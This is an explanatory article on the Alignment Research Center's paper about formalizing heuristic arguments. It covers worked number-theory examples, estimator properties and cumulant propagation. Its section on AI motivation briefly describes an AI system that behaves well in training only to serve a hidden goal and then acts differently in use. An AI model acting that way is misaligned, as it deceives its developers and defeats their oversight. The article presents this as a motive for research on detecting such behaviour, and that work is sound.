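# "Formalizing the presumption of independence": the Alignment Research Center's paper on heuristic arguments

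## What is the presumption of independence, and why did an AI alignment group study it?

The presumption of independence is a rule for making a best guess about two quantities when nobody knows how they relate. If X and Y are uncertain numbers, the rule assumes that the average of their product equals the product of their averages, or E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities, as with two coin tosses. Anyone who later finds a link between X and Y should revise the guess. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn it.

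Number theorists and physicists routinely make such guesses informally. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether the practice could be made as precise as mathematical proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 12 November 2022. It runs to about 60 pages, most of them appendices, and poses an open problem without solving it. A week later, Jenner (2022) summarised it for alignment researchers in *ARC paper*, describing it as ARC's second report and warning that it was "not explicitly about AI alignment".

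ARC's first report was about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a trained model to reveal what it has in some sense worked out about the world, including facts that its ordinary outputs do not show. In a short blog announcement, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ARC called the new problem "currently central" to its approach to ELK. The connection may not be obvious from the paper's main text, which deals with prime numbers, a hash function and balls on a pool table.

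### Twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many such pairs.

The prime number theorem implies that a number picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number two higher has about the same chance of being prime. The probability that both are prime is very hard to calculate, so Christiano and colleagues presume independence and multiply the two probabilities to get 1/ln²N. The expected number of pairs of primes below N that differ by 2 is then about N/ln²N. This grows without limit as N grows, and if one also treats the pairs as independent, infinitely many of them occur with probability 1.

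For N = 1,000,000 the formula gives about 5,240 pairs. The true count is 8,169.

Part of the shortfall comes from correlations that the first guess left out. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Only one of the three possible remainders of x leaves both x and x + 2 free of a factor of 3, a chance of 1/3, whereas independence would give 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Each larger prime brings a smaller reduction of the same kind. Together, the known corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, raising it to about 6,920. Most of the remaining shortfall arises because the formula gives every number below a million the same chance of being prime as a number near a million, although primes are more common among smaller numbers. An integral that lets the chance vary with x gives about 8,250, within 1%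 of the true count.

The opening argument gives the wrong answer for pairs of primes of the form (x, x + 1). The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. Yet the same argument estimates 5,240 pairs below a million, as before, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many.

Christiano and colleagues use this failure to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. Their simple estimate predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be surprising. (There are four, which is a little lucky even though the corrections raise the expected number to about 1.6.) The second is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the estimate completely. A heuristic argument is a chain of reasoning like a proof, except that some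 steps presume independence. Its probabilities measure only chance, so a conclusion with probability 1 can still be false.

The twin prime conjecture was still unproved in the autumn of 2026, so a surprise of this sort remains possible in principle. Mathematicians have proved that some gap no larger than a fixed bound occurs infinitely often between consecutive primes. Yitang Zhang obtained the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013, and the Polymath collaboration cut it to 246 the following year. It stayed there until the end of August 2026, when Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, reached 240. Several groups using AI went lower within days. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists results of 236 and 212, and one of 186 from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, with a computer-checked proof that takes two established estimates and some separately checked numerical bounds as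 inputs. The bound then fell to 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026), a manuscript of 4 September that the same model wrote at the mathematician Sharifi's prompting.

Current methods cannot bring these bounds down to 2. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher behind the 186 result, explained why in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*). Even if one assumes a strong unproved conjecture about how the primes spread out, these methods stop at 6. Going lower would mean overcoming the parity barrier, a structural limit on sieves, the filtering techniques behind all these results. Sieves have trouble telling numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number. According to Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, isolating pairs of primes exactly would take arithmetic information "well beyond our reach". The heuristic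 argument takes only three lines because it uses just the structure that people have noticed so far, whereas a proof has to rule out every other possible correlation.

### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem is a better test because mathematicians know the answer. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles completed the proof that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The paper's heuristic treatment follows one that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971.

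For a fixed a and any b no larger than a, aⁿ + bⁿ falls between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range that holds aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of those have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about ka are perfect nth powers, where k is one less than the nth root of 2 (0.19 when n = 4). If the two properties are independent, the expected number of values with both is a × ka ÷ aⁿ, or k/aⁿ⁻². The sum of this over every a grows without limit for n = 2 and, very slowly, for n = 3, but is finite for n = 4 and above. The resulting probability that a solution exists is 1 for n = 2 and n = 3, 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all higher exponents together.

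Christiano and colleagues then revise the 2.8% as a careful reader might, one consideration at a time.

They first check the small case a = 6, which contributed about half a percentage point of the total. The only fourth power between 6⁴ and twice 6⁴ is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, which is not a fourth power. (The paper places this difference between 4⁴ and 5⁴. It lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴, but the error doesn't affect the result.) Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%.

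The next adjustment accounts for a correlation between different values of a. Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another solution, so if no smaller solution exists, a new one cannot have a common factor. This removes about 39% of the candidates and lowers the estimated probability of a solution to 1.4%. The estimate then rises to 1.7%, because sums aⁿ + bⁿ and perfect powers are both more common at the lower end of the range and so coincide more often than evenly spread numbers would. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, and allowing for this raises the estimate by a third, to 2.2%. Other divisors lead to adjustments in both directions. Checking more small cases finally brings the probability down, since most of the chance of a solution lies there. After a modest number of checks, the heuristic argument gives 99.99% confidence that no exponent above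 3 has a solution.

For n = 3 the method fails outright. It predicts infinitely many solutions, thinly spread, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none. By the argument's own reckoning that had a probability of about 5%, which is suspicious without being decisive. The decisive consideration is an identity. Write A for a³ and B for b³. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(A³ + 6A²B + 3AB² − B³)³ + (−A³ + 3A²B + 6AB² + B³)³ = (3abc(A² + AB + B²))³.

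One solution therefore generates a much larger one, which generates a third, and these are not just multiples of the first. The presumption that solutions of different sizes are independent begins to look doubtful. Christiano and colleagues report that, on closer analysis, every large solution arises this way from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability of a solution goes from 1 to 0. Mathematicians discovered this centuries before anyone proved the full theorem, but a casual reader of the equation would be unlikely to notice it.

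The paper treats n = 3 as unusual, and offers a case where the same kind of argument did better than Leonhard Euler, who conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions either. The heuristic count predicts infinitely many, very sparsely scattered. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴. Two equations are too few to show how reliable the heuristic count is, but they do show that it looks much the same whether or not hidden structure makes it wrong.

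### The same step elsewhere, and Tao's two heuristics

SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. To estimate the chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros, one can treat the inputs to each internal operation as independent, which makes every output bit look like a fair coin toss. Each input then has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and since there are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

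The billiard example starts with 15 frictionless balls at random positions on the left half of a table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Sixty numbers describe their positions and velocities, but presuming that the balls are independent reduces the problem to tracking the distribution of one ball's four numbers. Under this presumption, each ball is almost exactly as likely to be on the right as on the left after 20 seconds. This misses the rare starts in which every ball travels almost straight up and down the table and never leaves the left half. Over long times, such starts account for most of the true bias to the left.

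Christiano and colleagues credit this way of reasoning to the mathematician Terence Tao, who set out two rules in a 2012 blog post on the ABC conjecture, another famous problem in number theory. Tao's "basic heuristic" is to expect events to behave as if independent when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. His "advanced heuristic" is for events with some obvious correlation and no others that anyone suspects. The rule is to account for whatever causes the obvious correlation, then treat the events as independent. The 30% correction for twin primes applies this second rule. The paper doesn't propose changing either rule.

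"Formalizing the presumption of independence" focuses on the words "obvious" and "suspected", which leave the decision to a mathematician's judgement. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, a program that would take a quantity and a set of arguments and return a best guess without needing an expert to rule out bad arguments. The closest existing tool is a random model such as Harald Cramér's from 1936, which replaces the primes with a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. Cramér's model misses the 30% correction. An obvious fix is to let people add proven facts about the primes and treat the primes as otherwise random. But without some limit on which facts they may add, people can steer the model to any conclusion they like.

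### What this has to do with AI

Christiano and colleagues explain their motive in Appendix F. Developers learn how a large neural network behaves mainly by running it on many examples. They choose the parameters that do best on training data, then test the result on examples they held back. The researchers think this works badly for failures too rare to turn up in a test, and for situations unlike any that the developers sampled. A failure that occurs once in a billion uses probably won't appear in a million trials. Testing also has trouble with a model that gives the right answer for an unexpected reason, because the test records only the answer. The researchers worry that over the long term these gaps could lead to catastrophe.

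Alignment researchers already had two ways to study a model. Interpretability aims to help people understand how the model works internally, but some networks may not work in a way people can understand, and it is unclear what "understanding" would mean. Formal verification means proving properties of the model with certainty, but Christiano and colleagues doubt there is good reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small models. They propose a third option, formal heuristic arguments, which a machine could check like proofs but whose conclusions would stay uncertain and open to revision, like the findings of interpretability. ARC later described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

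For rare failures, ARC hopes that an argument from the structure of a network might estimate a probability too small to measure by sampling, as the argument about SHA-256 does. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from late 2022, uses a story about a diamond in a vault to explain how such arguments might also help when a network gives right answers for the wrong reasons.

Cameras watch the diamond, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In the training examples, whenever the diamond appears to stay put, it has. Suppose researchers can explain, from the model's weights, why it so often predicts a steady image. This explanation, the "normal reason", is roughly that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the model again predicts an unchanged picture.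 The prediction is correct, so it would pass a test that compares predictions with camera footage. But the normal reason no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms changed. ARC proposes raising an alarm whenever the normal reason fails to cover a new case, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection.

Proof is poorly suited to explaining a model's behavior. If the model contains something like a detailed simulation of physics, nobody expects to prove from its weights that diamonds tend to persist. A heuristic argument might still explain the regularity, as the argument from ln N explains how common twin primes are. In Filan's (2023) podcast interview with Mark Xu, one of the paper's three authors, the link between the two lines of work was that a formal account of heuristic reasoning would provide a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

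ARC also suggested smaller versions of the problem. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In every training example where the far sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the near one, a single glider has passed over both. The task is to recognise when two separate gliders have triggered the sensors with the same timing. A more alarming application is detecting when an AI system that behaved well during training only because it served some other goal starts to behave differently once in use. ARC hoped that the change would show up as a different mechanism, even if it ran through the same parts of the network.

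Most of this plan was still to be carried out. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides it into three tasks: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for what real models do, and checking whether a given case falls under one. The paper on independence belongs to the first task, which ARC estimated took up about a third of its research at the time. ARC named the second as the main technical risk because it had no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible. It also raised the suspicion that the plan merely hides the hard part of alignment inside that search. It replied that a formal definition would make finding explanations a well-posed search problem, which would be progress even if the search proved too hard. This reply has some force, but it assumes a definition, and in November 2022 ARC had only a candidate that it considered inadequate. ARC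 also acknowledged in Appendix F that its two intended applications would not be "straightforward" even with a better definition.

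## What must a formal heuristic estimator do?

Mathematicians have an exact definition of a proof, which a program can apply. A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns one of three verdicts: the statement is true, it is false, or the proof does not settle the matter. Christiano and colleagues modelled the heuristic estimator on the proof verifier. The estimator must also be an efficient program, but it takes a formally defined quantity instead of a statement, and it always returns a best guess, even without any arguments. It can also estimate the probability that a claim is true, by treating the claim as a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

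A verifier needs only one proof, because no further argument can overturn a valid proof. Heuristic arguments are defeasible, so Alice may have a reason to think a claim true while Bob has a reason to think it false, and the estimator must combine the two. According to the Alignment Research Center's 2024 blog post *Research update*, the estimator's only purpose is to turn the arguments it receives into an estimate, so it does not have to find good arguments itself.

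Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Without any calculations, the estimator has no reason to favor any value from 0 to 9 for any of the 20 digits, so it should guess 4.5 for each and 90 for the total. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 should move the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second calculation, showing that the next digit is 4, should bring it back to 90. Given all 20 calculations, the estimator should return the exact sum, 78.

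### Six properties

G(X | Π) denotes the estimate of X given a set of arguments Π, where G stands for "guesser". The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have.

- Constant expectations: G(c | Π) = c for any constant c. The estimate of the number 2 is 2, whatever the arguments.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π) for any constants a and b. If the estimate for each of two digits is 4.5, the estimate for their sum is 9.
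- Respect for proofs: a proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument π* such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π*. Once the estimator has a proof that some quantity is a square, it cannot return a negative estimate for it.
- Independence of irrelevant arguments: G(X | Π, π*) = G(X | Π) if π* is irrelevant to X. The sixth digit of √101 should not affect the estimated number of twin primes.
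- Invariance to repetition and order: G(X | π₁, π₂) = G(X | π₂, π₁, π₁), and likewise for longer lists. Making the same point twice does not strengthen it.
- Presumption of independence: G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π) if nothing in Π suggests that X and Y are related. If X and Y are each 0 or 1 and each has an estimate of 1/2, the estimate for XY is 1/4.

The list narrows the problem, but it states the independence of irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence only informally. The paper does not define "irrelevant" or say exactly what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. This is the hardest part of the problem to formalise, and Tao's rules also left it to the mathematician's judgement.

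The exact properties are not enough to single out a sensible program. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), has a chapter that continues the project. Neyman found an efficient algorithm for estimating how often a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logical operations on bits, outputs 1 on random inputs. The algorithm satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

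Neyman also proved that no efficient algorithm can have these two properties and always keep its estimates between 0 and 1, unless P and PP, two classes of computational problem that complexity theorists generally believe differ, are the same. This does not rule out an efficient estimator with all six properties, because they require an estimate to stay in that range only once the estimator has a proof that it should. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six, and did not claim that the six were enough to make an estimator reasonable.

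"Formalizing the presumption of independence" uses a deliberately bad estimator to show what requiring linearity rules out. The estimator's arguments are proofs that X lies between two bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds available. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible estimator would treat them like two independent fair coin tosses and estimate AB as 1/4. The midpoint estimator has only the bounds 0 and 1, so it returns 1/2 for AB, and likewise for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products must equal 1 and the others 0, so their sum is provably 1. The estimator therefore returns 1 for the sum, but its four separate estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity.

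### How a valid argument can make an estimate worse

One might expect the list to include steady improvement, the property that a new argument never moves an estimate further from the truth:

|G(X | Π, π*) − X| ≤ |G(X | Π) − X|.

Christiano and colleagues left out the requirement that each new argument make the estimate more accurate, because they think even an ideal reasoner would sometimes violate it. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with nothing to favour either value, so that the estimate for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has doubled the error. The error also grows in the sum of digits example, where the first calculation moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5 although the answer is 78.

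An unbiased search for arguments will sometimes mislead in this way by chance. Someone who selects arguments in order to mislead can usually succeed, and Appendix E of the 2022 paper examines how far such cherry-picking can go. One example is the infinite sum

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where s lies between 1/2 and 1 and each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. Each argument calculates a single value of f. Since the estimator expects every uncalculated term to be 0 on average, its estimate is the total of the terms it has seen.

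The positive and negative terms offset each other enough that the full sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. Someone who presents only positive terms can therefore push the estimate as high as they like. An opponent can then use negative terms to bring it as low as they like, and the two can continue this forever. When s = 2/3, the variance of the sum is about 3.6, so the true value probably lies within 4 of zero. Yet the positive terms among roughly the first 300,000 terms bring the estimate to 100.

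The problem is milder for finite sums. A million terms of +1 or −1 would typically sum to within about 2,000 of zero, but someone who showed the estimator only the positive terms could raise its estimate to about 500,000.

An obvious remedy is a debate, in which one side tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it. Christiano and colleagues change the example slightly to show why this fails. Let f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that its average is still 0. The two sides take turns, each presenting one term at a time. The side that wants a high estimate presents the 2s in order, and the other side presents the −1s. Because the 2s are rarer, the kth of them comes at about position 3k in the series, while the kth −1 comes at about position 3k/2. Round k therefore changes the estimate by about

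2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(3k/2)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/(3k)ˢ.

This is positive whenever s is less than 1, and over many rounds the gains add up to infinity, although the true sum is finite. The side arguing for a high value wins because each of its terms has more effect, even though its opponent makes no mistakes.

Proving bounds on X does not solve the problem either. The appendix constructs a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but selecting certain terms can make the estimate swing between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

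Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate can still be a reasonable belief in light of its arguments, so long as nobody cherry-picked them. Correcting for cherry-picking would require reasoning about where the arguments came from, and their definition of an estimator makes no assumptions about that. They also say that the problem seems to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities, but they base this on the examples they had considered and could not define the well-behaved ones. They acknowledge that if a subtler form of cherry-picking affected arbitrary quantities, it would make their main goal impossible and "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments". In 2024, Christiano and colleagues still listed cherry-picked arguments as an unsolved challenge.

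### A test for candidate estimators

The main open problem in the 2022 paper is to find an estimator that accepts as many intuitively valid heuristic arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones. Suppose an informal argument concludes that a quantity X should be about μ, as the twin prime argument does for the number of pairs below some limit. The estimator accepts the argument if someone can translate it into a formal argument π for which G(X | π) = μ. The translation may be laborious but should be straightforward.

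Ruling out spurious arguments is harder, because there is no definition of one. Christiano and colleagues get around this by choosing cases where any large change to the estimate would astonish experts. In such a case, an argument that produces a large change is probably spurious. They therefore require that

there is a π such that, for every set of arguments Π containing π, G(X | Π) ≈ μ.

Once the estimator has the formal argument, its estimate should stay close to μ whatever other arguments it is given, including ones chosen to mislead. If cherry-picked arguments could skew its estimates of ordinary quantities, the estimator would fail, so the claim that cherry-picking affects only badly behaved quantities is very important.

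How close the estimate must stay depends on the problem. For the chance that some input to SHA-256 produces all zeros, arguments that shift the estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find. A shift of 2⁻¹²⁸ would still be minuscule, but an argument that justified it would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers.

Anyone could pass a test on a fixed list of examples by writing the expected answers into the program. The researchers therefore want an estimator to work on similar examples held back from its designers, and expected to maintain a large private collection of them. Number theory could supply many. After sampling from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in the field, they estimated that for more than 75% of the conjectures they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously,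 since they had no formal standard to guard against their own bias.

The test also relies on experts to know which revisions would be surprising. Someone who knew the heuristic estimate for a³ + b³ = c³, but not the identity that overturns it, might have put that equation on the list. An estimator that correctly changed its answer after seeing the identity would then have failed the test.

### Deductive and inductive estimation

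The definition of a heuristic estimator allows a program that only runs experiments. Such a program can estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 by trying random inputs and averaging the results, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. If 1,000 random inputs all produce 1, the circuit almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time. Christiano and colleagues concede that this evidence is much more convincing than a heuristic argument, which might have overlooked something important.

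The Alignment Research Center objects that sampling does not show why a circuit behaves as it does. Sampling works just as well on a circuit deliberately scrambled to hide its workings, whereas an efficient proof would have to unscramble it. The center thinks a heuristic argument could give the same kind of explanation as a proof, but not the same certainty.

Neyman gives the example of a circuit that takes three positive whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c. Sampling over a wide range of numbers would show that the circuit outputs 1 about a third of the time. An argument from the circuit's structure gives the same figure and explains it, because the two maximums are equal whenever b is the largest of the three. With that explanation, we can also pick out the rarer inputs for which the circuit outputs 1 for a different reason, which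 is that a = c.

A deductive estimator works from the definition of a quantity towards its value, while an inductive estimator observes some results and extrapolates to the rest. For example, if a calculation shows that one value in a sum of 2²⁵⁶ values is 1 higher than expected, a deductive estimator raises its estimate of the total by 1. An inductive estimator also treats that value as evidence about all the others. After seeing 1,000 random values that all equal 7, it might put the total at 7 × 2²⁵⁶, whereas a deductive estimator would barely change its estimate.

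In this case, the inductive estimate is almost certainly better. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to use both methods, but they chose to study deduction separately. They think that researchers have done less to formalise it, that it probably follows simpler rules, and that it might help explain how machine-learning systems behave.

The paper shows that banning randomness would not separate proofs from Monte Carlo estimates, because sampling can be made deterministic. An estimator can take a fixed but complicated function f whose outputs look random, and test the circuit on the inputs f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(k). This gives the same answer every time, and researchers strongly believe that for some functions such estimates approach the right value for every circuit. But the estimator is still extrapolating from the outputs it has seen, so it explains a circuit's behaviour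 no better than ordinary random sampling does.

Christiano and colleagues could not define "deductive" formally, so a program could not check for it. They use the idea to guide their choice of test cases and their search for algorithms.

The researchers also point out that some deductive arguments explain very little. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit with n input bits can prove that it always outputs 1, but each of the 2ⁿ checks still seems to work out by coincidence. They suggest scoring an explanation by how probable it makes the result, with a penalty for length. The score is roughly the logarithm of that probability minus the length of the argument. They consider this exact form unreasonable because some steps are more surprising than others.

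### Random models and logical induction

Cramér's random model already makes some heuristic arguments about the primes precise. A statement is likely to be true of the primes if it holds with high probability for Cramér's random set. The researchers estimate that this rule justifies roughly 30% of the conjectures in the Wikipedia category. Mathematicians still decide informally when the model applies, and it doesn't apply to SHA-256 or billiard balls. Adding a separate random model for each subject would produce a very long list of what Christiano and colleagues call "heuristic axioms".

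They would rather derive such models from simpler principles, and they sketch how this might work for the primes. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it. If one presumes that divisibility by different primes is independent, one can derive the 1/ln x rule that Cramér's model starts from.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is much broader in scope. It is one of several methods for assigning probabilities to arbitrary sentences of formal logic. These methods are mostly designed to keep the probabilities consistent and to learn from patterns, so that after seeing whether a property holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on, the reasoner eventually predicts the next case well. The heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would make such a reasoner more confident in the conjecture only if the reasoner had already seen similar arguments make good predictions.

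Christiano and colleagues see themselves in the same position. They have learned from experience that these arguments tend to work, and they want to find the rules that make them work. A neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might also learn to be a good heuristic estimator, but researchers would still have to find out what it had learned.

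## Has anyone found an estimator that meets the conditions?

No estimator that ARC had published by 2026 meets all six conditions. Cumulant propagation, the trial estimator in the 2022 paper, fails only one of them, respect for proofs. ARC has since made it far more accurate on some neural networks, but now judges it by a different standard.

### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues proposed starting with Boolean circuits. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is a fair coin toss. They hoped this case would lead to general heuristic arguments, much as propositional logic leads to the richer logic of ordinary mathematics.

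The simplest method presumes that the inputs to each gate are independent. If a gate's two inputs equal 1 with probabilities p and q, the method estimates that an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq and an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, the estimate is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The paper's example has three input bits. A circuit that reproduces its figures is

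XOR( AND(OR(z₁, z₂), XOR(z₁, z₃)), AND(OR(z₂, z₃), XOR(z₁, z₃)) ).

The method gives 3/4 for each OR gate, 1/2 for the inner XOR and 3/8 for each AND gate, all of which are correct. At the last gate it gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true value is 25%.

The error arises because the two AND gates share an input, so they tend to agree. Both equal 1 for two of the eight input combinations, or 25% of the time. If they were independent, the figure would be 9/64, or 14%. Anyone who points out this correlation can correct the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

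A good estimator should respond to such arguments in general. Suppose a proof shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when k apparently unrelated bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1, all equal 1. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be about 2⁻ᵏ. If another argument then shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double.

### Means, covariances and cumulants

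To develop such an estimator, Christiano and colleagues moved to arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply real numbers. Each input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is to estimate the circuit's average output.

Mean propagation tracks only the average value at each gate. It adds the averages at sum gates, which introduces no error, and multiplies them at product gates, which amounts to setting every covariance to zero. If z has mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0, when the true value is 1.

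Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each gate and the covariance of every pair. The average of a product is then exactly E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). In the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the two factors have averages 0 and 1, so mean propagation returns 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1, and covariance propagation returns the correct answer, 1.

The next step, working out how the product XY varies with a third quantity Z, requires a guess. The answer depends on how all three interact, and covariances describe only pairs. The method therefore assumes that X, Y and Z are jointly normal, in which case their averages and covariances determine everything else about their distribution.

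Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups. The average of a product of three variables splits into

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term is the third-order cumulant, the part of the relation that the averages and pairs do not account for. Similar formulas hold for any number of variables. Cumulant propagation passes cumulants through the circuit gate by gate and sets to zero any it does not track. For two variables, setting the cumulant to zero is the presumption of independence.

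Tracking every covariance in a circuit with n gates takes about n² steps, and the number of larger groups of gates grows much faster. An argument is therefore a list of the groups whose cumulants the estimator should track. Given several arguments, the estimator merges their lists, so repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change the estimate. For large groups, a well-chosen list can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

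Christiano and colleagues found that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but they reported no experiments. They also noted that one can easily construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than nothing.

### Negative estimates for squares

The average of a square cannot be negative, yet cumulant propagation often gives it a negative estimate. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. An argument tells the estimator to track the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z), which both have covariance 0.9, but leaves out (X, Z). Then

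E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

The estimator sets the missing covariance to zero and returns −1.2. No real quantities could have these covariances, because if X and Z both follow Y so closely, their covariance has to be at least 0.62.

One could replace a negative estimate with zero whenever a proof rules out negative values. Christiano and colleagues consider this "highly unsatisfying". The replacement discards all the information in the original estimate and sets the new one to the lowest value the proof allows, as if the untracked terms happened to cancel the tracked ones. A simple version also violates linearity.

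A more principled fix is to use maximum entropy, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Here that gives Cov(X, Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so an estimate of +0.42. The researchers think this is probably the right guess, and for covariances a program can find it in polynomial time.

With higher cumulants, the repair breaks down. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, while its third and fifth cumulants are 0. Cumulant propagation sets the untracked sixth cumulant to zero and estimates

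E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 instead of 103 for the average of X⁴.) Maximizing entropy cannot give a better value for the sixth cumulant, because no distribution attains the maximum. If we mix a normal distribution with a tiny chance of an enormous value, the entropy can approach its upper limit as that chance shrinks, while the sixth cumulant grows to infinity.

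In other cases a maximum exists, for example when we know how any five of six variables behave together but not how all six do. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to approximate this maximum in polynomial time.

### Should an estimator be able to predict its own errors?

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues looked for a further condition that might guide the search. Their starting point was that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could, it should already have corrected them. One formal version, which they call iterated estimation, is

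G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π. In the sum of digits example, the estimate without any arguments is 90. If the estimator has to guess what its estimate will be after it receives the first digit, it should again return 90, since nothing yet indicates whether the digit will be high or low.

A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of another quantity from fewer arguments. If the two were correlated, adding some multiple of the second quantity's estimate to the first quantity's estimate would make the first more accurate.

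Both conditions require the estimator to make estimates about its own output, which is awkward when the estimator is a complicated program. A designer could also satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for expressions of the form G(Y | Π), without making any other estimate more sensible.

The researchers therefore tried an alternative they call accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors to average to zero over a known distribution of problems or, more generally, to be uncorrelated with chosen "predictors", which are quantities that carry information about the answer. They tested this on two estimation problems and had difficulties with both.

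The first was to estimate the average product of several jointly normal variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. They conjectured that computing any accurate estimator is also intractable. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors.

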